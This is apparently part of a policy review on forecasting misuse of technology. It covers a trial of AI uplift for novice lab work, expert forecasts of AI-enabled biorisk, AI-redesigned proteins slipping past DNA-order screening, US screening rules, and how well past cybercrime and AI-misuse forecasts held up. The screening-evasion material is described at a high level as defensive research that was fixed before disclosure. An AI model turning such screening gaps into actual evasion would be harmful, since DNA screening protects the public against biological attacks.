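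The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect on the core tasks, because so few people in either group finished them. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. From a base of 6.6%, doubling the odds would mean about 12% of AI users finishing. The result is therefore good evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

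It does suggest that lack of information was not the main obstacle for these beginners. Even with the equipment, the materials and, in one group, some of the best AI models then available, more than nine in ten failed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells and what healthy ones look like. Participants who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells. On the DNA task, models often gave wrong answers, which a beginner would struggle to spot. AI users asked for their first materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

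However, some laboratory skills are a bigger barrier than others. More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. The other two core tasks proved much harder than expected.

The trial's organisers also supplied the laboratory and its contents, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Even a high success rate would therefore not have shown that a beginner could build a virus unaided.

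AI's effect could be larger now than it was in the trial, which used models from mid-2025 that much stronger ones have since replaced. Hong and colleagues point out that newer systems built for biology make fewer errors, that people are getting better at using AI, and that developers can connect models to automated laboratory equipment. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, so some of them probably missed help that was already available. For these reasons the researchers warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. A trial of novices also gives little evidence of how much AI helps a trained biologist, who can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question.

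### Forecasts that included the safeguards

Most forecasts of AI-assisted biological attacks cover only AI. The fullest attempt to include another technology is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists who had done well in forecasting tournaments.

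The researchers asked experts for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked for conditional forecasts, which assume that AI has gained some ability or that governments and companies have adopted some safeguard. The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives the experts' median answers.

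| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI equals a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with model safeguards and compulsory DNA-order screening | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk, and the safeguards remove 0.85 points, about nine-tenths of the increase. The experts evidently thought AI would be much less dangerous if the other parts remained hard to get.

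The exact numbers are less reliable than the direction. The experts forecast a slightly lower risk for a scenario in which half of all non-experts can make influenza virus than for one with a good score on a test, although the first sounds far more alarming. Forecasters may have read the scenarios differently, or taken the test score as a sign of other dangerous abilities.

Most participants also thought AI would not match the top team on the virology test until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The median expert had forecast a 1.5% risk if AI matched the team, so taken literally, their forecast should then have been 1.5%.

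In a later survey by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, well below 1.5%, although o3 had passed the virology test months earlier. The definition was also slightly broader, since it included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, in which 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists also predicted the outcome of Hong and colleagues' trial before seeing the results. The two panels contained different people, so the figures do not show that anyone changed their mind, but they suggest that when a model did pass the test, forecasters were less worried than the first panel had expected.

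Forecasts varied widely around the median. In the second survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a gap of at least 200-fold.

Their predictions for the laboratory trial can be checked.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
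| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, perhaps because people who have practised these techniques for years forget how hard they are to learn. There were only 17 virologists, so the gap between the groups could also be partly luck.

Forecasters expected AI to take longer to pass a virology test than it did, and then overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the lab. Both errors are easy to make if one treats test scores and practical help as the same thing. A forecaster who corrected only the first error would have worried too much about novices in 2025, while one who corrected only the second might now pay too little attention to how fast the models are improving.

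After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters expected that in a repeat of the trial, 7% of AI users would finish the core tasks with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. If a repeat found that 25% of AI users succeeded, against 5% of the others, their median estimate of outbreak risk would be 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would only roughly double the estimated risk, presumably because forecasters thought other obstacles would remain.

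### Redesigned proteins and a repair made in advance

Other AI tools design proteins, the molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. These tools can produce a protein that differs in sequence from a natural one but has roughly the same shape. This is useful for making medicines, but it also makes screening harder for DNA suppliers, because most screening software looks for resemblance to known dangerous sequences.

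Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft described the problem in an October 2023 technical report. A larger team then tested it with four DNA suppliers and published the results in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used freely available design software to produce about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

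Screening software caught nearly all of the proteins in their natural form but missed many of the redesigned versions. The team and the software's developers wrote updates, which took ten months of confidential work, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. The updated software still missed about 3% of the redesigned versions.

Those misses are hard to interpret because a redesigned protein that gets past the software may not work, and a customer with a working protein would still have to complete all the other steps needed to cause harm. Somewhat reassuringly, a separate laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that the design tools tested may not be good enough to change a protein so much that updated software misses it and still keep it working.

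Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tried a harder version of the test. Two of the four screening tools worked without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than the originals. The researchers conclude that updated screening works against today's widely used design tools, but warn that it will stop working if design tools one day produce functional proteins with almost no resemblance to natural ones.

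Suppliers could screen orders by predicting what a sequence does instead of checking what it looks like. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible because only a small share of possible proteins can function at all, and proposes starting with toxins. Wittmann and colleagues say no such system is ready for suppliers to use.

Among the AI cases, this is the clearest example of people finding a harmful combination before any known misuse. The researchers had the same advantage as Laurie and Clayton, who worked out in 2004 how hijacked computers would defeat a proposed charge on email. The design tools and the screening software already existed, so researchers could run one against the other and count the failures. They did not have to predict who would misuse the tools or how an offender would obtain the missing parts. They also had only a few software developers to warn, so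 the software could be repaired quietly. To avoid helping offenders, Wittmann and colleagues give the data behind their 2026 study only to people who apply for access.

### Who has to screen orders

A 2024 US framework made screening a condition of federal research funding. Scientists who received this funding were to buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that screened. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* summarises the requirements. In May 2025 the president ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

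The replacement for the 2024 rules arrived on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, explains the main changes. The 2024 rules relied largely on suppliers vouching for themselves. Under the new policy, suppliers must use screening software tested by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

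The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. A supplier with both publicly and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI adds that a future administration could rewrite the policy, and that NIST's part in it depends on funding. According to a Chinese report on the rules, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but was unsure that NIST would get the money.

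Congress could extend the requirement to every buyer. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would cover all suppliers that sell to American customers and test their screening, according to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute. NTI wants Congress to merge the Senate and House bills and pass the result early in the term that starts in January 2027. In June 2026, scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for compulsory screening in an *Open Letter* that GEN published. Major American suppliers have also backed legislation. Under such a law, firms that already pay for screening would no longer compete with firms that skip it.

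Britain, the EU and New Zealand have also put forward guidance or legislation on systematic screening, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*. No single international rule covers them all. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American requirements could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep their American customers. That incentive is weaker while the American rules apply only to federally funded buyers.

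### Screening or model safeguards

One argument for screening DNA orders is that it works whichever AI model a customer used, or if they used none. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a Microsoft-led account of the protein project, calls synthesis a "key choke point" because it is where digital designs become physical. The spammers' banks were a similar choke point, since blocking payments did not depend on recognising the spammers' emails. But three banks handled most of the spam trade, while DNA comes from many suppliers and from machines inside laboratories. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom Wang also cites, says that synthesis is not the only way to alter genetic material.

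Model safeguards are measures developers use to stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse and blocking attempts to trick it. They can interrupt someone much earlier than a DNA supplier can, and they apply to advice about laboratory work, which suppliers don't see. But each company's safeguards cover only its own models, and anyone who can download a model's files can try to remove its safeguards.

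The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that taking AI away from beginners in mid-2025 would have made little measurable difference to them. This might favour screening over model safeguards, but less so as models improve. Better protein design would also make screening less reliable, so progress in AI could make model safeguards more important for both reasons.

The Forecasting Research Institute's figures can't settle the dispute, because its summary gives only the combined effect of the two measures. A cut of nine-tenths in the added risk could come entirely from screening, entirely from model safeguards, or from two independent measures that would each remove about two-thirds on their own. The combined scenario also assumed that developers had to keep the most advanced models' files private and that major economies required suppliers to screen both customers and orders. Neither assumption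 holds today, so the 0.4% forecast doesn't apply to current conditions.

Experts whom the Federation of American Scientists (2026) consulted favoured several layers of defence, including model safeguards, limits on access and DNA-order screening. Layering helps most when the layers fail for different reasons. If the same AI system could both guide a beginner through the laboratory work and help disguise a DNA order, model safeguards and order screening would no longer fail independently. The chance of getting past both would then be higher than the product of their separate failure rates.

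Some supporters of DNA screening are preparing for it to become less useful. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, which presents a free screening system, predicts that screening will restrict access to dangerous material for perhaps many years, though protein design will gradually undermine it. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit with its own DNA security programme, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030. But in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian write that advances in AI could make screening less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would give it lower priority. The organisation has started a second programme on other physical chokepoints, including contract laboratories. Gronvall would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparation, which would help against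 an epidemic whether or not it was started with mail-order DNA.

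## Past forecasts of cybercrime and AI misuse, checked against events

Predictions about the laboratory trial were easy to check because the forecasters gave percentages and the researchers then counted how many participants finished. Most forecasts of crime are lists of threats or stories about an imagined future, without probabilities, so checking them requires deciding what counts as a success. Two useful measures are *precision*, the share of forecast harms that later occurred, and *recall*, the share of actual harms that had been forecast.

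Suppose a forecaster lists 20 threats and 16 of them occur within ten years. Over the same period, 25 serious harms appear, including those 16. Twenty-four cost $10 million each, and the other, which the forecaster missed, costs $760 million.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 16 of the 20 forecast threats occurred | 80% |
| Recall | 16 of the 25 harms were on the list | 64% |
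| Recall weighted by cost | $160 million of $1 billion in losses | 16% |

The forecaster can inflate precision by adding crimes that are already common, such as password theft. With 20 of these added, 36 of 40 entries come true and precision rises to 90%, but the additions provide no new information about the future. Vague wording also inflates precision, since a prediction of "theft of data" will come true in any year.

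Recall is harder to inflate but also harder to calculate, because someone has to decide which harms occurred and how to count them. A scorer who divides fraud into fifteen types will get a different answer from one who counts it as one harm.

### Project 2020

The International Cyber Security Protection Alliance (ICSPA), whose members included security companies, launched Project 2020 in 2012 to anticipate cybercrime over the next eight years. Europol, the EU's police agency, led the work. The project's white paper came out in September 2013, according to ABI Research's *Project 2020* (2013).

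ICSPA's *Scenarios for the Future of Cybercrime* used a method designed to find combinations of technologies. The security company Trend Micro summarised the threats that security firms were reporting in 2012. A Europol team reviewed scientific abstracts and other public material on emerging technologies, and two workshops added ideas. The team then mapped how the technologies depended on one another and looked for criminal opportunities in the map. It turned the results into three stories, about a 23-year-old called Kinuko, two companies and the fictional country of South Sylvania. A panel of outside experts reviewed a draft.

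The paper sorts the crimes in these stories into seven categories:

- breaking into systems for money or some other gain
- spying on communications
- tampering with data or networks
- destroying data
- hijacking other people's computing power
- selling counterfeits
- ways of avoiding detection

It adds 17 more specific activities that "may be more apparent" by 2020. They include botnets that hijack cloud computing, attacks on power supplies, trade in stolen virtual goods, gang wars fought online, and a market for devices that block mood-recognition software.

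Neither list mentions ransomware, and the words "ransom" and "extortion" appear nowhere in the paper. Digital currency appears as something to attack or steal. In South Sylvania's story, for example, an intruder steals millions of "Ochips", a proposed global virtual currency. Young and Yung had also treated electronic money mainly as something to steal in 1996.

The ICSPA paper covers most of the elements of ransomware, including break-ins, the destruction of data, virtual currencies and "crime as a service", in which criminals rent their tools to others. It also considers how thieves make money from data, but it describes them selling the data to third parties, such as burglars, underground dealers and even legitimate companies. Ransomware attackers instead demand payment from the victim. Reveton was already collecting small ransoms through vouchers in 2012, and CryptoLocker began demanding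 bitcoin in the year the paper appeared.

### Where the 84% came from

Victoria Baines, who had led the work on Project 2020 at Europol, spoke in 2022 to M3AAWG, an industry group that works against online abuse. According to the group's account of the talk, the project's participants found that 84% of the cybercrimes it had anticipated "actually manifested".

The participants were therefore assessing their own work. In *Scenarios for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Baines and Ferguson likewise describe the review of Project 2020 as their own, and Ferguson worked at Trend Micro, which had taken part in the original project. Assessing one's own forecasts is better than forgetting them, and forecasters know best what they meant, but they also have a reason to be generous in doubtful cases.

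M3AAWG does not say how many crimes the participants scored or what rule they used. Scoring each of the 17 listed activities yes or no cannot produce 84%, because 14 successes would be 82% and 15 would be 88%. Scoring the seven broad categories that way cannot produce it either, because six successes would be 86%. The participants must have used a different list, such as one drawn from the stories, or given partial marks.

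The wording gives scorers a lot of discretion. A forecast that an activity "may be more apparent" is correct if the activity becomes slightly more common, and arguably cannot be wrong, since "may" also allows for the opposite. "Sophisticated reputation manipulation" could describe anything from a state propaganda campaign to fake restaurant reviews. The forecast of a market for mood-recognition blockers is one of the few specific enough to be clearly wrong.

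Many of the forecasts also described threats that already existed. ICSPA acknowledges that the "vast majority" of the threats in its seven categories were already present to some degree in 2012. Someone who predicted only that every current cybercrime would continue might therefore have scored nearly as well. Security Boulevard's *20/20 hindsight shows that foresight wasn't 20/20* (2020) similarly suggests that some one-year predictions succeeded because they described trends already under way.

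Even if the scoring was fair, the 84% figure measures precision, so it leaves out every crime the project did not anticipate, including ransomware. A determined scorer could count ransomware as a success under "intrusion for monetary or other benefit", but that would credit the project with foreseeing a business it never described.

The white paper's failures should count against its foresight if its successes count as evidence for it. A reasonable defence is that the white paper never claimed to make predictions. It calls its stories plausible in some parts of the world, not inevitable in all, and says it deliberately made the spread of new technology somewhat ambitious. But Trend Micro's *Future Imperfect*, which announced the review, refers to "the predictions made in the white paper" and asks what the project got right.

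### A review that recorded its misses

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed four scenarios for cybersecurity in 2025 that they had helped write in 2018. The scenarios covered the spread of quantum computers, the loss of privacy to precise data, a split between internets run by companies and by governments, and an AI system that defends networks automatically. In *Cybersecurity futures 2025*, Merrill and Weber (2025) sorted events into four groups rather than giving an overall score: those the scenarios got right, those they underestimated, those they missed and those nobody could have foreseen.

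Merrill and Weber credit the scenarios with expecting AI to advance in sudden jumps and governments to treat advanced technology as a national asset. The scenarios' misses include ransomware. Merrill and Weber call this omission "an ironic and unacceptable miss" and blame it on too much attention to technologies and too little to economic organisation and incentives.

The Berkeley team had less excuse than ICSPA, because the WannaCry ransomware attack had made headlines around the world the year before. Ransomware technology was familiar by 2018, but the team did not foresee the growth of a business in which developers rent ransomware to other criminals, who carry out the attacks. Both teams, working five years apart with different methods, overlooked the same crime while concentrating on what new technology would make possible.

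In *Reflections On 2020*, the research firm Forrester also graded its own predictions, but with another improvement: it published its grading scale, so readers can at least dispute the grades. An A requires proof, and a C means there was some evidence but not enough.

### Project 2030

Baines and Ferguson repeated the exercise for 2030, and Trend Micro published the results in 2021. They again started with current threat reports and a search of research and patents. They also asked 101 specialists whether 32 statements about 2030 were too ambitious, about right or not ambitious enough. The stories are set in a fictional city called New San Joban.

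This time the list of current threats includes ransomware, and extortion is one of eight categories of future crime. Both additions reflect what had happened by 2020, so they are not evidence of better foresight.

The treatment of money is an improvement because each story includes a way for criminals to get paid, which Project 2020's account of virtual currency did not. In New San Joban, hackers take over street lights and make them call premium-rate phone numbers, whose owners collect the charges. The city has also abolished cash, and its digital currency offers no anonymity, so criminals ship banknotes abroad to exchange them for cryptocurrency.

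Two of the forecasts about AI can be provisionally checked. Baines and Ferguson wrote that they could not rule out live deepfake calls from a "family member asking for money". Criminals now make such calls, at least with cloned voices, but recorded losses are still small.

The other forecast was that criminals would sell AI tools to people with little technical skill, greatly increasing the number of offenders who manage software instead of hacking. The evidence on this conflicts. CybelAngel's *Europol Predicts Cybercrime ‘Velocity Gap’ Will Widen in 2026*, a post by a security company, quotes Europol as finding that AI already lets "even low-skilled actors" carry out complex crimes at scale. Hughes and colleagues' study of cybercrime forums found that AI gave such people little help, but its evidence largely stops at the end of 2025, so both could be right about different periods.

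The survey answers are harder to score. For example, 63% of the specialists found it plausible that by 2030 cybersecurity "will largely consist of AI offense and defense", but that percentage is not a probability estimate, and "largely" is not defined.

### The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) focused specifically on AI and grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford of specialists in AI, cybersecurity, drones and counterterrorism. On the first day they discussed possible attacks and then defences. A smaller group met the next day to vote on which defences seemed useful and practical. Brundage and colleagues then did more research and circulated a draft to the participants and other experts.

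*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covers technologies that already existed, at least as research demonstrations, or were plausible within five years, by early 2023. It calls its scenarios illustrations, "not intended to be definitive forecasts". However, co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh says in the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm* that the report covers the next five to ten years. Its score depends heavily on which deadline is used.

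The table covers six of the scenarios. The third column gives anything the scenario says the offender would need besides AI.

| Scenario | AI's role | Complement named | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-building chatbots | Hold long conversations, and perhaps later appear on video | None | Happened, mostly with people in charge |
| Tailored phishing | Finds a lure that suits one victim | A freelancer to write the malware, a market for stolen passwords | Partly happened |
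| "WannaLaugh" ransomware | Finds new software flaws | Bitcoin, unpatched devices | No epidemic of this kind |
| Automated ransomware services | Talks to victims and processes payments | An existing ransomware business | Partly happened |
| Fake videos of state leaders | Makes them appear to say inflammatory things | None | Happened |
| Bomb in a cleaning robot | Recognises a minister's face | Explosives, an untraceable cash purchase | No known case |

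The chatbot scenario was the most accurate, though its timing was too early. By late 2024, more than a year after the five-year limit, scam workers were using ChatGPT every day and making short video calls with swapped faces. Brundage and colleagues did not say how such a scam would collect its money, but this mattered little because romance-baiting gangs already had payment channels. Elsewhere in the report, they suggested that attackers might no longer need to speak their targets' language, which closely matches what translation has done for scam centres.

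In the phishing scenario, an AI system detects that a security manager called Jackie likes model trains and suggests a fake brochure. A freelancer adds the malware, and the attackers put her password up for sale. The work is divided much as it is on the card forums. Criminals now use AI to write phishing emails, but phishing complaints to the FBI fell by about a third between 2023 and 2025, so any increase in harm does not appear in those figures.

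WannaLaugh comes closest to fully describing how AI could combine with other technologies to cause harm. In it, organised criminals use AI to find software flaws, infect hundreds of millions of devices and force tens of millions of people to pay €300 each in bitcoin. Twenty million payments would bring in €6 billion, several times the total ransomware payments Chainalysis counted for 2025.

The scenario was mistaken because it scaled up WannaCry without accounting for how few victims paid. It assumed tens of millions of payments from hundreds of millions of infections, or roughly one victim in ten, but only 0.4% of WannaCry's victims paid. At that rate, 200 million infections would produce 800,000 payments, or €240 million. Faults in WannaCry's software may have made its payment rate unusually low, but the gangs that prospered demanded large sums from far fewer victims.

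The forecast about ransomware services was right about a shortage of labour. Gangs have used language models to search stolen files and prepare for negotiations, but there is little evidence that chatbots have taken over the negotiating.

In March 2022, an unconvincing fake video showed Ukraine's president telling soldiers to surrender. A later fake of Singapore's prime minister was good enough to help fraudsters steal money. Brundage and colleagues had correctly forecast the capability, but they had listed such videos as a political threat, and the Singapore fake was used for fraud.

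The same six scenarios can produce very different scores.

| Scoring rule | Successes | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A clear case by February 2023 | 1 at most | 17% |
| A clear case by late 2026 | 2 | 33% |
| Partial cases count too | 4 | 67% |
| WannaLaugh counts because ransomware still uses bitcoin | 5 | 83% |

The most generous rule gives almost the same figure that Project 2020's participants gave themselves. Six scenarios are too few to judge the whole report, and a different six would give different numbers, but the range shows how much the result depends on the rule.

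### Two exercises from 2020

*AI-enabled future crime* (2020), by Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues at University College London, ranks 20 possible crimes collected from research, news and fiction. Over two days, 31 people from universities, business, police and government compared the crimes by how much harm each would do, how much criminals would gain, how easy it would be to carry out, and how hard it would be to stop. The forecasts look 15 years ahead, so any judgment of their accuracy today is provisional.

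| Threats of highest concern | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Audio and video impersonation (ranked top) | Routine in some scams, but a small share of recorded losses |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | No known attack |
| Tailored phishing | Criminals use AI, but complaints to the FBI have fallen |
| Disruption of systems controlled by AI | Shown in research; criminal losses unknown |
| Large-scale blackmail | At least one AI-assisted campaign, against dozens of victims |
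| AI-written fake news | Easy to produce; effects hard to measure |

Putting impersonation first was a good choice, although AI accounted for only about 1% of the impersonation losses that American businesses reported in 2025, excluding undetected deepfakes. The label is also open to dispute. A strict scorer would exclude Grok's sexual images because they were neither audio nor video, though they were among the most widespread harms from AI fakery.

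Asking what criminals would gain covers the business side of crime, which Project 2020 neglected, but it doesn't identify what else a crime needs. For example, a panel can judge blackmail very profitable if it assumes the victim has a safe way to pay.

Later in 2020, Europol, Trend Micro and UNICRI, a United Nations crime research institute, published *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*. They described existing criminal uses of AI and suggested future ones, but gave no comparable ranking. The suggested future uses included persuasive large-scale scams, malware that searches documents for useful information, tricks to defeat face and voice recognition, and ransomware that uses AI to choose targets and avoid detection.

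The ransomware forecast was right that gangs would use AI but probably wrong about where it would help most. Gangs already had plenty of ways to break into systems, and the more interesting uses of AI have come after the theft, in searching stolen files. The separate forecast about searching documents came closer to describing this. Neither using AI to break in nor using it to search stolen files has visibly raised ransom income.

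The London panel's ranking gives readers more to check than a list of possible uses, which can only be incomplete, because the order of the threats can turn out to be wrong. The Europol group described in more detail how AI might fit into an attack, so readers can see which step it got wrong. Neither group gave probabilities or expected losses.

### Three kinds of error

A single score hides the differences between mistakes that need different remedies.

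Some forecasts name the wrong combination. Project 2020 paired virtual currency with theft, but extortion became the larger business. Bill Gates assumed in his forecast about spam that senders would use their own computers, but spammers used botnets. The forecasters needed to ask how offenders would combine technologies and who would pay them. Better data on how fast each technology was improving would not have corrected either mistake.

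Other forecasts name the right combination of technologies but get the date wrong. May expected anonymous markets within about ten years, but the first large one took more than twenty. The 2018 chatbot scenario came true less than two years after its five-year limit. Forecasters often make this error because they base the date on the component that is already available instead of the one still missing. Once the date passes, people stop paying attention, even if the forecast is otherwise good.

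A forecast can also get the combination right and the scale wrong. WannaLaugh correctly combined ransomware, bitcoin and unpatched devices, but greatly overestimated how many people would pay. Scammers do use deepfake calls to impersonate relatives, but recorded losses are a tiny fraction of those from investment fraud. Forecasters could catch many of these errors before publication by roughly estimating how many victims would pay and how much.

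The categories can overlap. Bell's forecast of an assassination market got the combination wrong, because the market lacked willing killers whom strangers could trust. It also got the scale wrong, because he expected the market to frighten most officials out of office. A scorer may also be unable to tell a failed forecast from an early one. Young and Yung's forecast looked like a failure in 2005 but merely early by 2013.

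### How much a score can show

People who score old forecasts know how events turned out, so they are likely to read vague sentences in light of what happened and to remember the harms that became famous. In 2012, for example, ransomware was one of dozens of minor crimes, and most of the others stayed minor. ICSPA's failure to foresee it is easier to criticise now that the ransom totals are known. A forecaster who had given each of these crimes its own entry would have caught ransomware, but most of the entries would have been false alarms.

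Loose wording makes this worse. The 17% to 83% range for the 2018 scenarios comes entirely from how strictly the same sentences are read. So a difference of ten or twenty points between two forecasting teams is weak evidence of which is better, unless the same people scored both under the same rules.

Forecasts of AI misuse are harder to check because victims often cannot tell whether an offender used AI. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented AI-based attack, but noted that it might be hard to tell AI from human labour or simple automation. A scorer could mark a correct forecast as wrong because nobody recorded the evidence.

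Accuracy is also not the only purpose of these exercises, and a scenario can be useful even if it never happens. According to M3AAWG, Baines described the scenarios as a way to prepare and said there is "no excuse for failing to prepare". The UK Government's *Cyber Trust Review* assessed how a British project from 2004 had affected government and other organisations.

A predicted harm may not happen because people acted on the warning. Wittmann and colleagues warned that redesigned proteins could get past DNA screening, and suppliers updated their software. If nobody ever exploits the gap, someone scoring biosecurity forecasts in 2035 could count that warning as a false alarm.

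## Official attempts to list risky combinations of technologies

The Project 2020 team looked for future crimes by mapping how technologies depended on one another. In August 2025 the British government published *Emerging technologies and their effect on cyber security* (Ash, Thomas and Anthi, 2025), which started by counting combinations instead. Ash, Thomas and Anthi asked which pairs of new technologies would create security risks over the next five to ten years. They define convergence, their term for the combining of technologies, as a tendency for unrelated technologies to become "more closely integrated and even unified" as they develop.

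### How 46 technologies became 11 pairs

1. Ash and colleagues drew up a long list from three reports on emerging technology, by the funding agency Innovate UK, NATO and the consultancy McKinsey.
2. They shortened it by asking whether each technology would be in wide use within five years, how much it could disrupt cybersecurity, and whether the government had made it a priority. They agreed a shortlist of 46 with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).
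3. Forty-six technologies make 46 × 45 ÷ 2 = 1,035 pairs, too many to review by hand. A program therefore searched Google Scholar for each pair together with the word "cyber" and recorded the number of results from 2021 to 2024.
4. AI dominated the counts. To avoid reviewing little else, the team took one member of each pair from the highest-scoring technologies and the other from anywhere on the shortlist, preferring pairs with high counts. They settled on 11.
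5. They searched four academic databases for work on each pair, followed up the references in the papers they kept, and looked separately at reports from think tanks and other organisations.

The shortlist contains both "automated vehicles" and "autonomous vehicles", so some of the 1,035 pairs are near duplicates. It includes nuclear fusion and room-temperature superconductors, although the team meant to exclude anything unlikely to be in wide use within five years. The published table has only 45 entries and omits digital twins (software models of real objects, kept up to date with sensor data), even though the team reviewed a pair that includes them.

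| Pair | Papers found | Papers kept |
|---|---|---|
| AI and digital twins | 2,083 | 27 |
| AI and blockchain | 75 | 19 |
| AI and the internet of things | 264 | 18 |
| AI and personalised medicine | 241 | 18 |
| Quantum communications and the internet of things | 250 | 18 |
| Quantum communications and low-orbit satellites | 28 | 11 |
| Edge computing and the internet of things | 112 | 8 |
| Brain–computer interfaces and robotics | 268 | 7 |
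| Biological computing and the internet of things | 2 | 5 |
| AI and quantum sensing | 42 | 1 |
| Swarms and neurotechnology | 0 | 0 |

Following up references explains how the team kept five papers on biological computing after finding only two.

### What the review found about AI

The internet of things consists of everyday devices and sensors connected to the internet, such as heart monitors and traffic lights. Ash and colleagues found no evidence that combining AI with these devices creates "a transformative new cyber security paradigm". Data theft and malware are still the main threats, but they can do more damage when many devices supply data for automated decisions. AI also adds some weaknesses, since an attacker could send a model false sensor readings or corrupt the data it learns from.

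Ash and colleagues' medical example is a 2021 flaw in connected infusion pumps that could have let an attacker change a patient's dose. The pumps had weak communication links, and AI did not cause the problem. They suggest that AI monitoring might have helped by spotting any tampering.

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that is very hard to alter, like Bitcoin's public ledger. When a system combines AI with a blockchain, an attacker might trick the model into a bad decision, which the ledger would preserve. Bugs in smart contracts, which are programs that make payments automatically, could cost users money. A permanent record can also conflict with people's legal right to have their data erased. These are all risks to the combined system or its users. The list omits offenders' use of blockchains to get paid, which was the risk that mattered most for ransomware.

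The researchers report that few papers studied convergence directly, so they had to drop the word from some searches and infer security risks from papers on other subjects. None of the 18 papers on AI and personalised medicine dealt directly with how combining the two affects cybersecurity. The team read only English-language sources, and they acknowledge that funding and fashion may have given AI too much weight. They also say their review cannot show how likely any pair is to cause harm or how serious the harm would be.

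They are less careful about swarms (groups of robots or programs that coordinate with one another) and neurotechnology, the pair for which they found no publications. They conclude that this pair currently raises no significant cybersecurity concerns. But the lack of publications could mean either that the pair is harmless or that nobody has noticed the danger.

### What a count of papers measures

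The number of papers that mention two technologies depends on how popular each one is. In an invented example, 100,000 papers mention "cyber", of which 40,000 also mention AI and 20,000 mention the internet of things. If the two topics were independent, 8,000 papers would mention both, so a count of 8,500 would be barely above chance. Two obscure technologies mentioned in 100 and 200 of the papers would appear together in 0.2 papers by chance, so 20 joint mentions would be a hundred times the expected number. A ranking by raw counts would still put AI and the internet of things far ahead of the obscure pair.

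Search words also cause errors. "Cyber" brought in many papers on cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software, and many of those papers had nothing to do with security.

The shortlist limits the results before any counting starts because it covers emerging technologies, while many harms depend on services that people have used for years.

| Harm | Parts on the shortlist | Parts missing from it |
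|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | Blockchain | Malware, cryptocurrency exchanges |
| Romance-baiting scams | AI, blockchain | Messaging apps, dating sites, money laundering |
| Sexual deepfakes on X | AI | Social networks |

Sexual deepfakes are arguably outside a cybersecurity study, but the other two are ordinary cybercrime.

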